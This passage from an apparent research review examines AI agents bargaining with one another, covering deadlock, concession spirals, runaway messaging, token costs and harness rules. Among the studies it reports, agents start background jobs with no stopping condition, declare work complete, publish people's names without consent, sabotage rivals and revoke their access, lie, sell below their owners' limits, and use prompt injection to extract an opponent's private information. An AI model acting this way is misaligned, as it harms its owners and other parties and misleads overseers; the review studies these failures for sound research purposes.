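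Cash's management decisions come closer to bargaining than its late-night messages do. Claudius asked Cash for leniency on behalf of customers, and Cash was supposed to resist. Cash refused more than a hundred requests but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole sale price. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which left them acting like a friend who wants to be nice.

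A manager can look tough on the measure its owner is watching while conceding in a different form. Similarly, if an owner sets a minimum price for a haggle but says nothing about delivery, warranties or returns, the agent could hold the price and give away the margin through those other terms.

More forceful prompts eventually stopped most of the overnight rambling and unwise discounts. Prompts can therefore do more to end pointless conversations than the results on aggressive bargaining might suggest. Forcing Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was among the most effective changes. Adding the manager helped little and may have done harm.

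### Nine days of replies

A conversation between two agents can last for days if a person tells both of them to keep answering. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Most of the agents shared a Discord server, including Ash and Flux, which ran on the Kimi K2.5 model.

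The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down Flux. The logs later showed that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose, in four ways:

1. Someone asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped.
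2. The same person asked Ash to monitor a file that it changed every time it checked. Ash handed the job to two background programs with no stopping condition and declared the setup complete.
3. Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but it resolved the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes.
4. Each agent received an instruction to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. They were still exchanging messages at least nine days later.

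Only the fourth attempt produced a long conversation, and in that attempt the agents' instructions required them to reply and ask another question every time. The case is good evidence that two agents won't necessarily override a bad rule, but it does little to show that ordinary agents fall into endless conversation on their own, especially since Flux ended the third exchange without help.

Over the nine days, Ash and Flux gradually turned their exchange into a joint project and designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. Because they were not just repeating themselves, a check that flagged only repeated messages would have missed the problem. A haggling agent could similarly settle on a price and then move on to discussing future cooperation, writing new messages that don't affect the deal.

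Flux also set up a scheduled job that checks indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Such a job can restart a conversation after both agents fall silent, so a harness that waits for silence might stop the messages but leave the job running. Shapira and colleagues point out that the person who started the exchange didn't own the agents. An outsider could run up an owner's computing bill the same way.

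### What a long exchange costs

The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens over nine days. This figure could mean two things, which imply very different bills. It corresponds to 300 messages of 200 tokens each if it counts only the text of the messages, but only 24 such messages if it also counts all the text that the models reread.

The model rereads the whole transcript before each message, so input tokens grow faster than the number of messages. At 200 tokens per message, 30 messages require 87,000 input tokens and 300 require about 9 million.

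If a model costs $3 per million input tokens, reading alone would cost the two owners about 26 cents in total for a 30-message negotiation, which is little even for a $12 item, the median in Project Deal. For 300 messages, it would cost about $27. The reading cost would cancel the $2.68 that a seller gained from using a stronger model after about 95 messages, and would equal the price of the $12 item after about 200.

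These totals leave out the instructions, which the model also rereads. OpenClaw, the software behind Ash and Flux, inserts several files of instructions and personal details into the model's input on every turn. If those files came to 5,000 tokens, they would add 150,000 tokens to a 30-message haggle, more than all the rereading of earlier messages. In short haggles, a long prompt can therefore add more tokens than an opponent's long messages.

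Caching lowers the bill because the provider stores its work on text the model has already read. On each later turn, only the agent's own last message and the reply to it are new. Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the stored text and nothing extra for storing it.

| Messages of 200 tokens | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87,000 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
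| 300 | 8,970,000 | $26.91 | $3.01 |

With caching, the longer exchange costs about 53 times as much as the shorter one, down from 103 times. The two agents can't normally share a cache because each starts from a different private prompt.

Caching also works best when replies come quickly. Providers keep cached text for a limited time, so an agent that replies once every few hours may pay the full price at each turn. A slow exchange like the one between Ash and Flux could cost more per message than a fast one of the same length.

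Shortening the transcript does more to limit the growth. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important and then compresses the conversation. If a harness kept the transcript to 20,000 tokens, 300 messages would require about 5 million input tokens instead of 9 million, and each further message would use the same number of input tokens as the last. But the summary may drop an offer or a reason. An agent with no record of offering $78 may offer it again, which could prolong the haggle.

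One owner may bear more of the cost than the other. A simple program that keeps sending the same counter-offer costs almost nothing to run, while the owner of the language model on the other side pays for it to read a growing transcript. A seller could exploit this to drain the buyer's computing budget. Limiting the number of messages would cap the buyer's expense.

### Concessions under pressure

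An agent can decide to leave a conversation and still fail to leave. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent, Ash, that published a document naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologized and offered to remove the name, but Alex rejected the offer and demanded more. Ash then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and eventually agreed to leave the server.

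This dispute was between a person, Alex, and an agent, Ash, rather than two agents. It also wasn't a concession spiral, because Alex conceded nothing. But it shows that an agent can keep making bigger concessions when the other side only has to reject each offer. Ash had done something wrong, and it seemed to judge how much it owed by how angry Alex was.

When Alex demanded that Ash delete its whole memory file, Ash first offered to do so, then refused, even when another agent argued for deletion. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone addressed it again. It had no way to mute the channel or stop processing messages, and the researchers argue that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here without one. Sellers' agents in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues had the same problem.

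The other participants spent over an hour extracting a promise from Ash, and Ash's owner then overrode it with one message telling Ash to stay. An agent that knows which decisions are its owner's to make could end the haggling earlier by passing the demand on to its owner.

### Conflict loops and truces

Agents can also respond to each other with escalating sabotage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) studied how agents behave when they meet as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In one experiment, agents with access to the same computer system were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that the agents began to fight within four hours of noticing one another because they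 concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the escalation in *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026). Agents wrote programs to shut down their rivals' work, then hid those programs or made them restart, and finally revoked the rivals' access to the system. Each step responded to the last and went further. This resembles a concession spiral, but with growing attacks instead of growing concessions.

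These cases were not haggling, because the agents had no price to discuss and, at the start, no reason to think anyone was there to talk to. Their instructions were also incompatible. Only one version of the program could end up in use, so no deal was possible unless an owner changed the task.

Anthropic ran 120 trials per model, and 新智元 reports that 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents removed their hostile programs, apologized in written notes, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. Asking for help was the right outcome, because the agents could not have resolved their incompatible instructions by themselves, but they did it only after damaging one another's work.

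Agents also fail to coordinate in more ordinary jobs. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared resources such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments. In all four, the groups did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about people, and some stalled more as the team grew.

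A single agent that serves everyone has all the users' preferences, so it has nothing to negotiate. Separate agents have to pass that information along, and some food orders failed because an agent tried to place them before reading its messages. A buyer and a seller usually can't avoid this problem by sharing one agent, because each has a reason to keep its reservation price private. Their agents can make the same mistake if one commits to a price without taking in the other's latest offer.

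## How far shared training explains the patterns

Many of the pairs that failed ran on a single model, including the manager and the shopkeeper that chatted through the night in Anthropic's office shop. The evidence only partly supports the explanation that both sides had the same habits and that training had inclined them to agree. A model accepts worse terms when its training rewards it for closing deals. But copies of one model don't clearly fail more often than pairs of different models, and deadlock depends more on how capable the models are.

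### What the hypothesis claims

The shared-training hypothesis is that the four patterns arise because both agents have the same trained habits, which reinforce each other. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of which is the same from one company to the next. Post-training then rewards it for following instructions and giving answers that people approve of, which favours helpful, polite and accommodating replies. A person's impatience or stubbornness can offset these habits, but nothing offsets them when two such models deal with each other.

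The shared-training explanation combines two claims, that the agents are alike and that they lean towards agreement. Either could be true without the other. For example, Anthropic had copies of its models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all of them lose if everyone does it. The copies could talk to each other and settled on the same strategy, but then they all betrayed each other at the same moment and did badly.

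The effects of a shared habit also add up in some results and cancel out in others. Suppose each model's readiness to yield is scored from 0 to 10. How soon two agents agree depends on the sum of their scores, since either can end the haggle by giving way. The price depends on the difference, because a yielding seller lowers it and a yielding buyer raises it. Two copies of a model that scores 2 have a sum of 4, two copies of one that scores 8 have a sum of 16, and a mixed pair has a sum of 10. The difference is 0 for both pairs of copies and 6 for the mixed pair. Pairs of copies should therefore vary more than mixed pairs in how soon they agree, but less in how they divide the gain.

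The hypothesis also predicts that a model will haggle less agreeably before post-training than after it. Changing the instructions should have a limited effect, because the habits are in the model rather than the prompt. Still, giving two copies very different instructions should make them less alike.

Comparing pairs of the same model with pairs of different models can't by itself show how far shared training explains the patterns. If all companies train their models on similar text with similar rewards, even different models will share most habits. The comparison then detects only the habits that differ between models. Detecting the habits common to all of them requires a comparison with people, or with models that haven't been through post-training.

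### Other explanations

Weak capability is the best-supported alternative explanation for deadlock. When a deal is possible, copies of small models often reach the round limit without agreeing, but copies of the strongest models almost never do. The strong models have also been through post-training and face their own copies, so shared training isn't enough to cause deadlock.

The prompt or the harness could also cause these patterns. A prompt may never mention the cost of delay, and a harness may give an agent no way to leave. In either case, the same models should behave differently once the prompt or harness is changed.

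Repetition may also come from how models generate text. A model continues a transcript with whatever is likely to come next, and if "82 is my final price" has already appeared four times, a fifth is quite likely. This should affect pairs of different models as well as pairs of copies, and get worse as a loop goes on. Researchers could test this by showing each agent only the current offers instead of the whole conversation.

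Finally, the models may have learned their habits from people. Their training text includes a great deal of human haggling, and people split the difference too. If this is the cause, agents should haggle much as people do.

### How alike copies are

Copies of a model can make very similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When a group of agents had to build something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could see what the others were doing.

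Anthropic calls such agents "low variance". They differ only in their model, surrounding software and context, so when all three are the same, the agents tend to do the same thing. The company expects more variety outside the lab, where agents will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

Similarity between agents affected prices when they were all sellers in the same market. Three to eight agents sold an identical product with a wholesale price of 10, and each had to maximize its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

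A buyer's agent and a seller's agent are less alike than these sellers, because they have opposite goals and different private information. Two copies of the same model can still share habits, such as answering every courtesy with another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the way two Claude models drift into talk of spiritual bliss with the way AI art tends to become caricature when an AI recreates it over and over. The comparison suggests that a slight bias can compound. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth message would be more than four times as effusive as the first. Concessions with a gain above 1 grow in the same way, but nobody has measured whether copies have higher gains than mixed pairs.

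### Copies and mixed pairs in 15,000 haggles

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of pairs of identical models with mixed pairs. Five models from 2025 haggled over products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, which gave 25 pairings. All pairings used the same 600 listings, 400 with a bargaining range and 200 without. The agents made binding offers through a separate command, could quit at any time, and had at most ten rounds.

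The table covers the 400 listings where a deal was possible. For deals with other models, each figure is the average of a model's results as a buyer and as a seller.

| Model | Deals with a copy | Deals with other models | Buyer's share of the range with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.3% | 96.2% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 93.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 38.9% |
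| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.0% | 91.1% | 29.8% |

Pairs of agents running the same model closed 95.4% of the possible deals on average, and mixed pairs closed 93.5%. Both averages include every model equally often as buyer and as seller, so the gap doesn't come from a different mix of models. Four of the five models closed a larger share of deals with a copy of themselves, but with so few models the gap could easily be chance. The failures also include cases where an agent quit, so these rates don't measure deadlock alone.

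The yielding model correctly predicts that copies divide the gain more consistently than mixed pairs. The buyer's share ranged from 30% to 49% among copies and from 12% to 62% among mixed pairs. The model also predicts that copies vary more in how often they agree, but they varied less. The standard deviation of the deal rate was 3.9 percentage points across the five pairs of copies and 5.3 across the twenty mixed pairs.

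Copies of the same model did not split the gain equally either. Their buyers got 37% of it on average, the same as in mixed pairs, probably because the seller always named the first price. All the agents had the same long prompt, which recommended opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions. This may have hidden differences between the models that would appear under shorter prompts.

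When no price was acceptable to both sides, mixed pairs made more bad deals than pairs running on the same model. With o3 as the buyer, sellers running on GPT-4.1 accepted a price below their minimum in 11.5% of haggles, and sellers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, while sellers running on o3 never did. The GPT-4.1 and Gemini sellers failed because they gave way to a stronger opponent with different habits, not because two similar agents encouraged each other.

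The most accommodating buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, 86.4%. It conceded 67% of its remaining room in each round, faster than any other buyer, and kept only 24% of the bargaining range. Among the sellers, o3 had both the largest share of the bargaining range and the highest deal rate. It opened at about three times its minimum, well above the others, and then conceded fastest. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on helpful and agreeable defaults when an agent has to compete.

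Mixed pairs had a clearer advantage in Yao and colleagues' resource game, at least when goals conflicted. The game rewards agents for discovering what the other side needs, which two agents with the same blind spots may fail to do. Haggling over a single price offers no such reward, so shared habits may matter more when a deal has several terms.

### The same model with better support

Copies of a model can also cooperate very well. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on negotiation cases from an American business school. In a job-offer case with several terms, 23 pairs of students captured an average of 87.4% of the possible joint gain. The researchers then ran the same case 20 times with copies of each model on both sides. They repeated this with a harness that, before each message, added one step to track what both sides wanted and another to plan the next move.

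| Negotiators | Joint gain, plain | Joint gain, with planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The last three models in the table did significantly worse than the students without the planning steps, but no model did with them. The researchers changed neither the training nor the pairing, so the missing 20% or so of the gain can't be an inevitable result of putting two copies together. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 agree easily, and never timed out in the tasks that Liu and colleagues set, but without the planning steps they leave part of the gain unclaimed.

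The results provide little evidence about deadlock, because one condition for selecting the 13 models from the initial 326 was that two copies reliably walked away when no deal was possible. The researchers also tested pairs of copies and mixed pairs on different cases, so the two groups' joint gains can't be compared directly.

Models also differ more in their behavior than shared training might suggest. In *PieArena*, Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of about 40% and GPT-5.2 at about 34%, while xAI's models ranged from single digits to the low teens. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bought stock from suppliers with different bargaining styles. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.596. The spread in scores was about four times as large across models as across supplier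 types.

None of the 18 models bargained suppliers down to their costs. This may be because the models share a habit of settling early, but a buyer that can't see a supplier's costs also has no way of knowing when the price has reached them.

### Conceding without conversation

People and models can make the same gains while haggling quite differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a program that used Bayesian statistics to infer the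 other players' values from their decisions.

In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gain and GPT-4o 62%. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, up to five for one, and proposed swaps that gained them little or lost them money. The other models usually accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more than it gave and was often refused, but it still captured the most, between 74% and 80% depending on the number of colours.

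Models often missed later gains by accepting offers quickly, because a player that has traded away its chips can't use them in a better trade. In one game, a player accepted a swap worth $1.80 and then lacked the red chips for a swap worth $2.00 on the next turn.

The players could only propose, accept or decline, not send messages, so escalating compliments can't explain the models' concessions. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue may be responsible, along with a tendency to avoid risk and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, but they didn't test any of these explanations. Every group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models, both from 2024, would have conceded as much to people.

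The gains hardly changed when the model drafted several proposals and then used a second call to choose among them. This fits the view that the habit lies in the model. But the second prompt asked for more careful thought, not tougher bargaining, so it wasn't a strong test.

### Comparing agents with human hagglers

In the chip game, models gave away more than people did, which suggests they didn't simply learn to haggle from people. Human norms could explain an even split, but not an offer of five chips for one.

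Records from eBay support the same conclusion. Bergemann and colleagues summarize a study by Backus and others of more than 25 million haggles on the site. Sellers lowered their prices and buyers raised their offers as haggling went on, and more patient buyers paid less. The reversed concessions in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* don't fit the pattern of falling prices and rising offers. In one transcript, a buyer's agent running on GPT-4o-mini bids $480, drops to $475 and then to $450, and later returns to $480 and closes the deal. Weak capability is a more likely cause than imitation.

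The human explanation works better for midpoint settlement, which is common among people too. Psychologists have long known that the first offer pulls the final price towards it. The same study tested this effect on agents by raising the seller's opening price for a camera from $520 to $550. An agent that always met the seller halfway from a fixed bid would have paid $15 more. Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $14.80 more on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro $12.50 and Gemini 1.5 Flash $5.40. Two opening prices are too few to establish that any of the models was splitting the difference.

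Agents can also settle on a midpoint after haggling that looks careful. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, a seller asks $1,400 for a laptop, the buyer bids $950, and the seller comes down to $1,150. The buyer then offers $1,050, halfway between the last two offers, and the seller accepts. The private limits are $900 and $1,200, so the price is also the middle of that range. The offers don't show whether the agents worked out the middle of the range or just took the midpoint of their last two offers.

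What a program learns from people also depends on what its training rewards. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Green and Plunkett, who trained simpler bargaining programs on eBay's records and rewarded them for good results. These programs outperformed people by making bolder opening offers and bargaining for longer than people did.

### What happens when training rewards agreement

The most direct evidence on rewards comes from a second experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, who retrained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to haggle. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining. They then learned by reinforcement, haggling with GPT-4.1 and receiving a score for each attempt. The table shows how the 14B model did as a seller against GPT-4.1 when a deal was possible. The last column is the product of the two before it.

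| Stage | Deals closed | Share of the range in those deals | Share counting failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before bargaining training | 97.3% | 39% | 38% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 58% | 29% |
| After reinforcement | 99.0% | 40% | 40% |

The model learned to hold out through imitation training, and it then lost half of its possible sales. Reinforcement learning reversed this almost completely, which the researchers attribute to the scoring. The model earned points for its share of the bargaining range if it made a deal within its own limit, and none of these points if it refused a deal or accepted one outside that limit. Any acceptable deal was therefore worth something, but refusing a bad deal was worth no more than accepting it.

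When no deal was possible and o3-mini was the buyer, the smaller model sold below its minimum in 4.0% of haggles before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement. The 14B model almost never did so at any stage. A reward that favours agreement can therefore lead an agent to break its limits, but a more capable model may be less prone to this. The researchers recommend an explicit penalty for deals that violate the agent's limit.

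Reinforcement learning can also make agents tougher. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, training reduced the small model's share of games with excessive concessions from 17.3% to 13.6%, and raised the share in which it strongly protected its own interests from 17.3% to 24.2%. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.77 on the reward used for training, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, scored 0.40. Both models closed deals at about the same rate, so the trained model didn't get its better prices by losing sales.

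These results show that reinforcement does not always make a model agreeable. Its effect depends on which outcomes earn a reward. In one price-haggling task, the model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* learned to use phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" in 13.3% of its messages. However, two agents trained to be tough in this way could easily end up in a repetitive loop.

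Feedback can change a model's bargaining without retraining. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* scores a buyer on how much it saves, how far it moves the seller from the opening price, and how closely the purchase matches its preferences. The researchers weighted these measures using people's judgements of pairs of transcripts. The score predicted those judgements better than profit did (0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing). Placing the feedback in the prompt raised deal rates for several models, as did fine-tuning.

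None of these experiments compares a model before and after the post-training that turned it into an assistant. Bergemann and colleagues call their starting models "base", but a model that closes 97% of its deals through structured commands has evidently already learned to follow instructions. The comparison is hard to run fairly because a model trained only to predict text may not obey a prompt to act as a buyer. Researchers would have to guide it with sample haggles, which would also teach it a style of bargaining. The claim that ordinary post-training makes agents concede therefore remains plausible but untested.

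### Why prompts mattered at MIT and hardly at all in Project Deal

A contest run by researchers at MIT provides the best evidence that instructions matter (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). In the contest, 278 people from over 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 negotiating agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three cases: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

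GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and force). Warm agents earned more overall, but only because they reached more deals. In the deals they closed, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals but reached fewer of them and had longer conversations. Long conversations were more likely to end without a deal, presumably in part because agents that are stuck keep talking.

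Warm agents in the MIT contest asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language. An agent can do all of this without lowering its price, so the contest's result need not conflict with the tournament in which the most accommodating buyer closed the fewest deals. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that agents also needed to stand up for their own interests.

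In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on prices. Several differences between the two studies can explain this.

The main difference between the MIT and Project Deal studies is what they measured. In the MIT study, warmth helped by preventing negotiations from breaking down. The Project Deal estimates cover only the prices of items that sold, so they leave out the failed negotiations, where a change in tone would have mattered most. The two studies do disagree about dominance, which in the MIT study raised the value an agent claimed even in completed deals.

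The instructions also differed in strength. The contestants could test their prompts against other agents, received feedback on a trial round and had five more days to experiment before the final. In Project Deal, people just mentioned their wishes in a short interview, which changes a prompt far less than a strategy refined over days.

Project Deal was also too small to detect moderate effects. The MIT contest could detect much smaller differences, although its 180,098 negotiations are not independent because they involve only 451 agents. Agents in the office market could also turn to another buyer or seller, which limited what aggressive tactics could achieve. Walsh quotes the MIT professor Jared Curhan as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

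The two studies are mostly compatible, since a casual instruction may do little while a carefully developed prompt can change how often agents reach a deal and who gains from it. But people in the MIT study chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who chose warmth may also have been better at writing prompts. Randomly adding warm or cold wording to the same prompts would separate the effect of warmth from that of skill.

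The agents in the contest probably shared most of their training, since OpenAI provided the access to models, yet their results varied widely with their prompts. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote prompts for agents that then haggled for them, and the outcomes varied more than when people haggled in person. Agents in real markets will have owners with different aims and ways of expressing them, so those agents may be much less alike than Anthropic's identical copies.

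Some weaknesses seem to come from the training that models share. One of the MIT agents that claimed the most value hid instructions in its messages to make the other agent reveal private information, a technique called prompt injection. This worked because models learn to follow instructions and don't always distinguish their owner's from an opponent's. A person would probably have recognized the trick. Echoing, in which an agent takes on the other side's role, also persists, even in models that reason before they reply.

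### Which causes have been tested

In the table, "tested" means researchers changed the cause and measured the pattern or something close to it. "Suggestive" means there is only indirect evidence, such as a few transcripts or a related failure.

| Possible cause | Deadlock | Midpoint settlement | Concession spiral | Runaway messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on both sides | Tested, no clear increase | Suggestive | Untested | Suggestive |
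| Training that rewards agreement | Suggestive, may reduce it | Untested | Suggestive, for one-sided concessions | Untested |
| Weak capability | Tested, strong link | Suggestive | Suggestive | Untested |
| Instructions in the prompt | Suggestive | Untested | Suggestive | Tested, strong link in one pair |
| Harness | Suggestive | Suggestive | Untested | Suggestive |
| Repetition in generated text | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
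| Norms learned from people | Untested | Suggestive | Suggestive, points against it | Untested |

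## Experiments that change the rules of exchange

Changing the rules of a haggle is easier than retraining the models, because the harness can enforce the same rules on any agent. Rules can cap how long two agents talk and keep them within their owners' limits, but they have much less influence on whether the price is good. Researchers have tested only a few rules on pairs of haggling agents. Much of the other evidence comes from simulated opponents, auctions and sales pitches.

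### Round caps, deadlines and fees

With a round cap, the harness stops the exchange after a fixed number of messages, which limits both deadlock and runaway messaging whatever the agents do. If messages are 200 tokens long and input costs $3 per million tokens, a cap of 12 messages keeps the cost of rereading them to at most about four cents.

A cap on messages ends a negotiation whether the agents are looping or making slow progress. Two agents haggling over the lamp might be stuck with the buyer offering 78 and the seller asking 82, even though the buyer would pay up to 90 and the seller would accept 70. The cap prevents further messages, but it also loses a deal worth a combined 20 to the two agents. Many of Qwen3-14B's timeouts in the tests by Liu and colleagues also lost deals that both sides could have accepted.

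If the agents know about the cap, it becomes a deadline. A deadline can prompt concessions, but it also gives power to whoever makes the last offer. Suppose the seller's agent opens and each side may make six offers, so the buyer's agent makes the last one. If that agent knew the seller's minimum was 70, it could wait and then offer 71, leaving the seller a choice between a gain of 1 and nothing. If it had to guess the minimum and guessed too low, the deal would fail because neither side would have any offers left.

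Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a deadline effect into TERMS-Bench, which tests negotiation agents against simulated opponents (*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*). The opponent becomes more likely to accept an offer as the rounds run out, and this effect grows in proportion to the square root of the fraction of rounds used. In a ten-round negotiation, it reaches 32% of its final size after one round and 71% after five. The researchers chose this formula, so it isn't evidence that language models respond to deadlines in the same way.

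A fee per message gives agents a reason to stop before the cap. Suppose each message about the lamp costs its sender $0.50. A buyer's agent that holds out at $78 against an asking price of $82 can gain at most $4, and eight more messages would use that up. Charging the sender also deters a cheap program that keeps repeating one counter-offer to increase the other side's computing bill. But the fee also applies to useful questions, such as whether the lamp works, and it can influence an agent only if the prompt mentions it.

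In a version of TERMS-Bench with a fee, seven models each bought from a series of simulated suppliers and paid a fixed cost per deal period plus another for every round. Five models never went bankrupt and finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 finished with $110 and went bankrupt in one of four sessions, while GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions. These balances reflect both the fee and bargaining skill, so they don't show whether the fee made any model write less. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides the closest evidence from pairs of AI agents. In its tests with discounting, a higher stated cost of delay for the buyer shortened haggles.

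### Typed messages

With typed messages, an agent has to label each message as an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, and put the price in a separate field. This separates binding moves from the surrounding conversation, so the harness doesn't have to infer whether "that sounds fair" closes a sale.

Albayaydh and Zhao designed such a scheme to run on two standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and exchange messages. Neither standard checks whether a negotiation makes sense. Under the scheme, an acceptance must identify the offer it accepts, a rejection ends the talks and must give a reason, and nobody can move the deadline. A program between the agents returns invalid messages to the sender and forwards suspicious ones with a warning.

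The paper tests the scheme on its task of dividing two goods, where an even split yields 75% of the maximum. Each of two small Llama models haggled 30 times under each set of rules.

| Model | Rules | Agreements | Share of the maximum in deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Typed | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
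| Llama-3.1-8B | Typed and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The rise in agreements is partly a measurement effect. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three free conversations that Llama-3.1-8B had supposedly failed and found that two had ended in agreement. In one, the agent never wrote the word "ACCEPT", and in the other it wrote the word on the wrong line. The true rate was about 97%, so typed messages mainly made agreements easier to detect. In the third conversation, an agent attached an acceptance to its own counter-offer. The required reference to an earlier offer would expose this confusion.

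Llama 4 Scout also made clearly better deals with typed messages, while Llama-3.1-8B didn't. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that checking made the results more consistent for both models. The spread of results fell a lot for Llama-3.1-8B, but the drop for Llama 4 Scout was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Some of the published rules could distort a haggle. One forbids the shares that the two agents claim in their latest proposals from adding up to more than the whole. Taken literally, this rule means that if the first agent asks for 80% of a good, the second may ask for no more than 20%, which leaves little to bargain over. Another, called the anti-thrashing rule, requires an agent to give a reason if it makes its own terms worse twice in a row. In a haggle over one price, two ordinary concessions in a row would trigger this rule. It could slow a concession spiral, but an agent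 could still repeat the same offer until the deadline.

Typed messages didn't prevent deadlock in a harder task. Three agents had six rounds to agree on who would do each of five jobs, and all three had to accept exactly the same assignment. They succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect the task was too hard for a small model, but they kept no transcripts that could confirm this.

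The free text that accompanies a typed offer can still affect the price. In TERMS-Bench, the same rules determine all opponents' prices, but some opponents send messages that reveal their attitude and others send neutral ones. All 13 models got a smaller share of the bargaining range, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the messages revealed the opponent's attitude. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friendly wording that draws out concessions and to pressure that makes agents behave erratically.

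### Stating a role and reading before acting

A required field can also remind an agent whom it represents. To reduce echoing, Shekkizhar and colleagues made agents fill in a short description of their role before the message in every reply. The harness passed on only the message, so any benefit had to come from making the model write down its role first.

With this reply format, echoing fell to 9% on average across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The test left out Google's Gemini 2.5 models because they couldn't reliably combine tools with the format. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rates without the format, so the 9% can't be fairly compared with the study's overall averages. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had little room to improve because their rates were already mostly below 10%.

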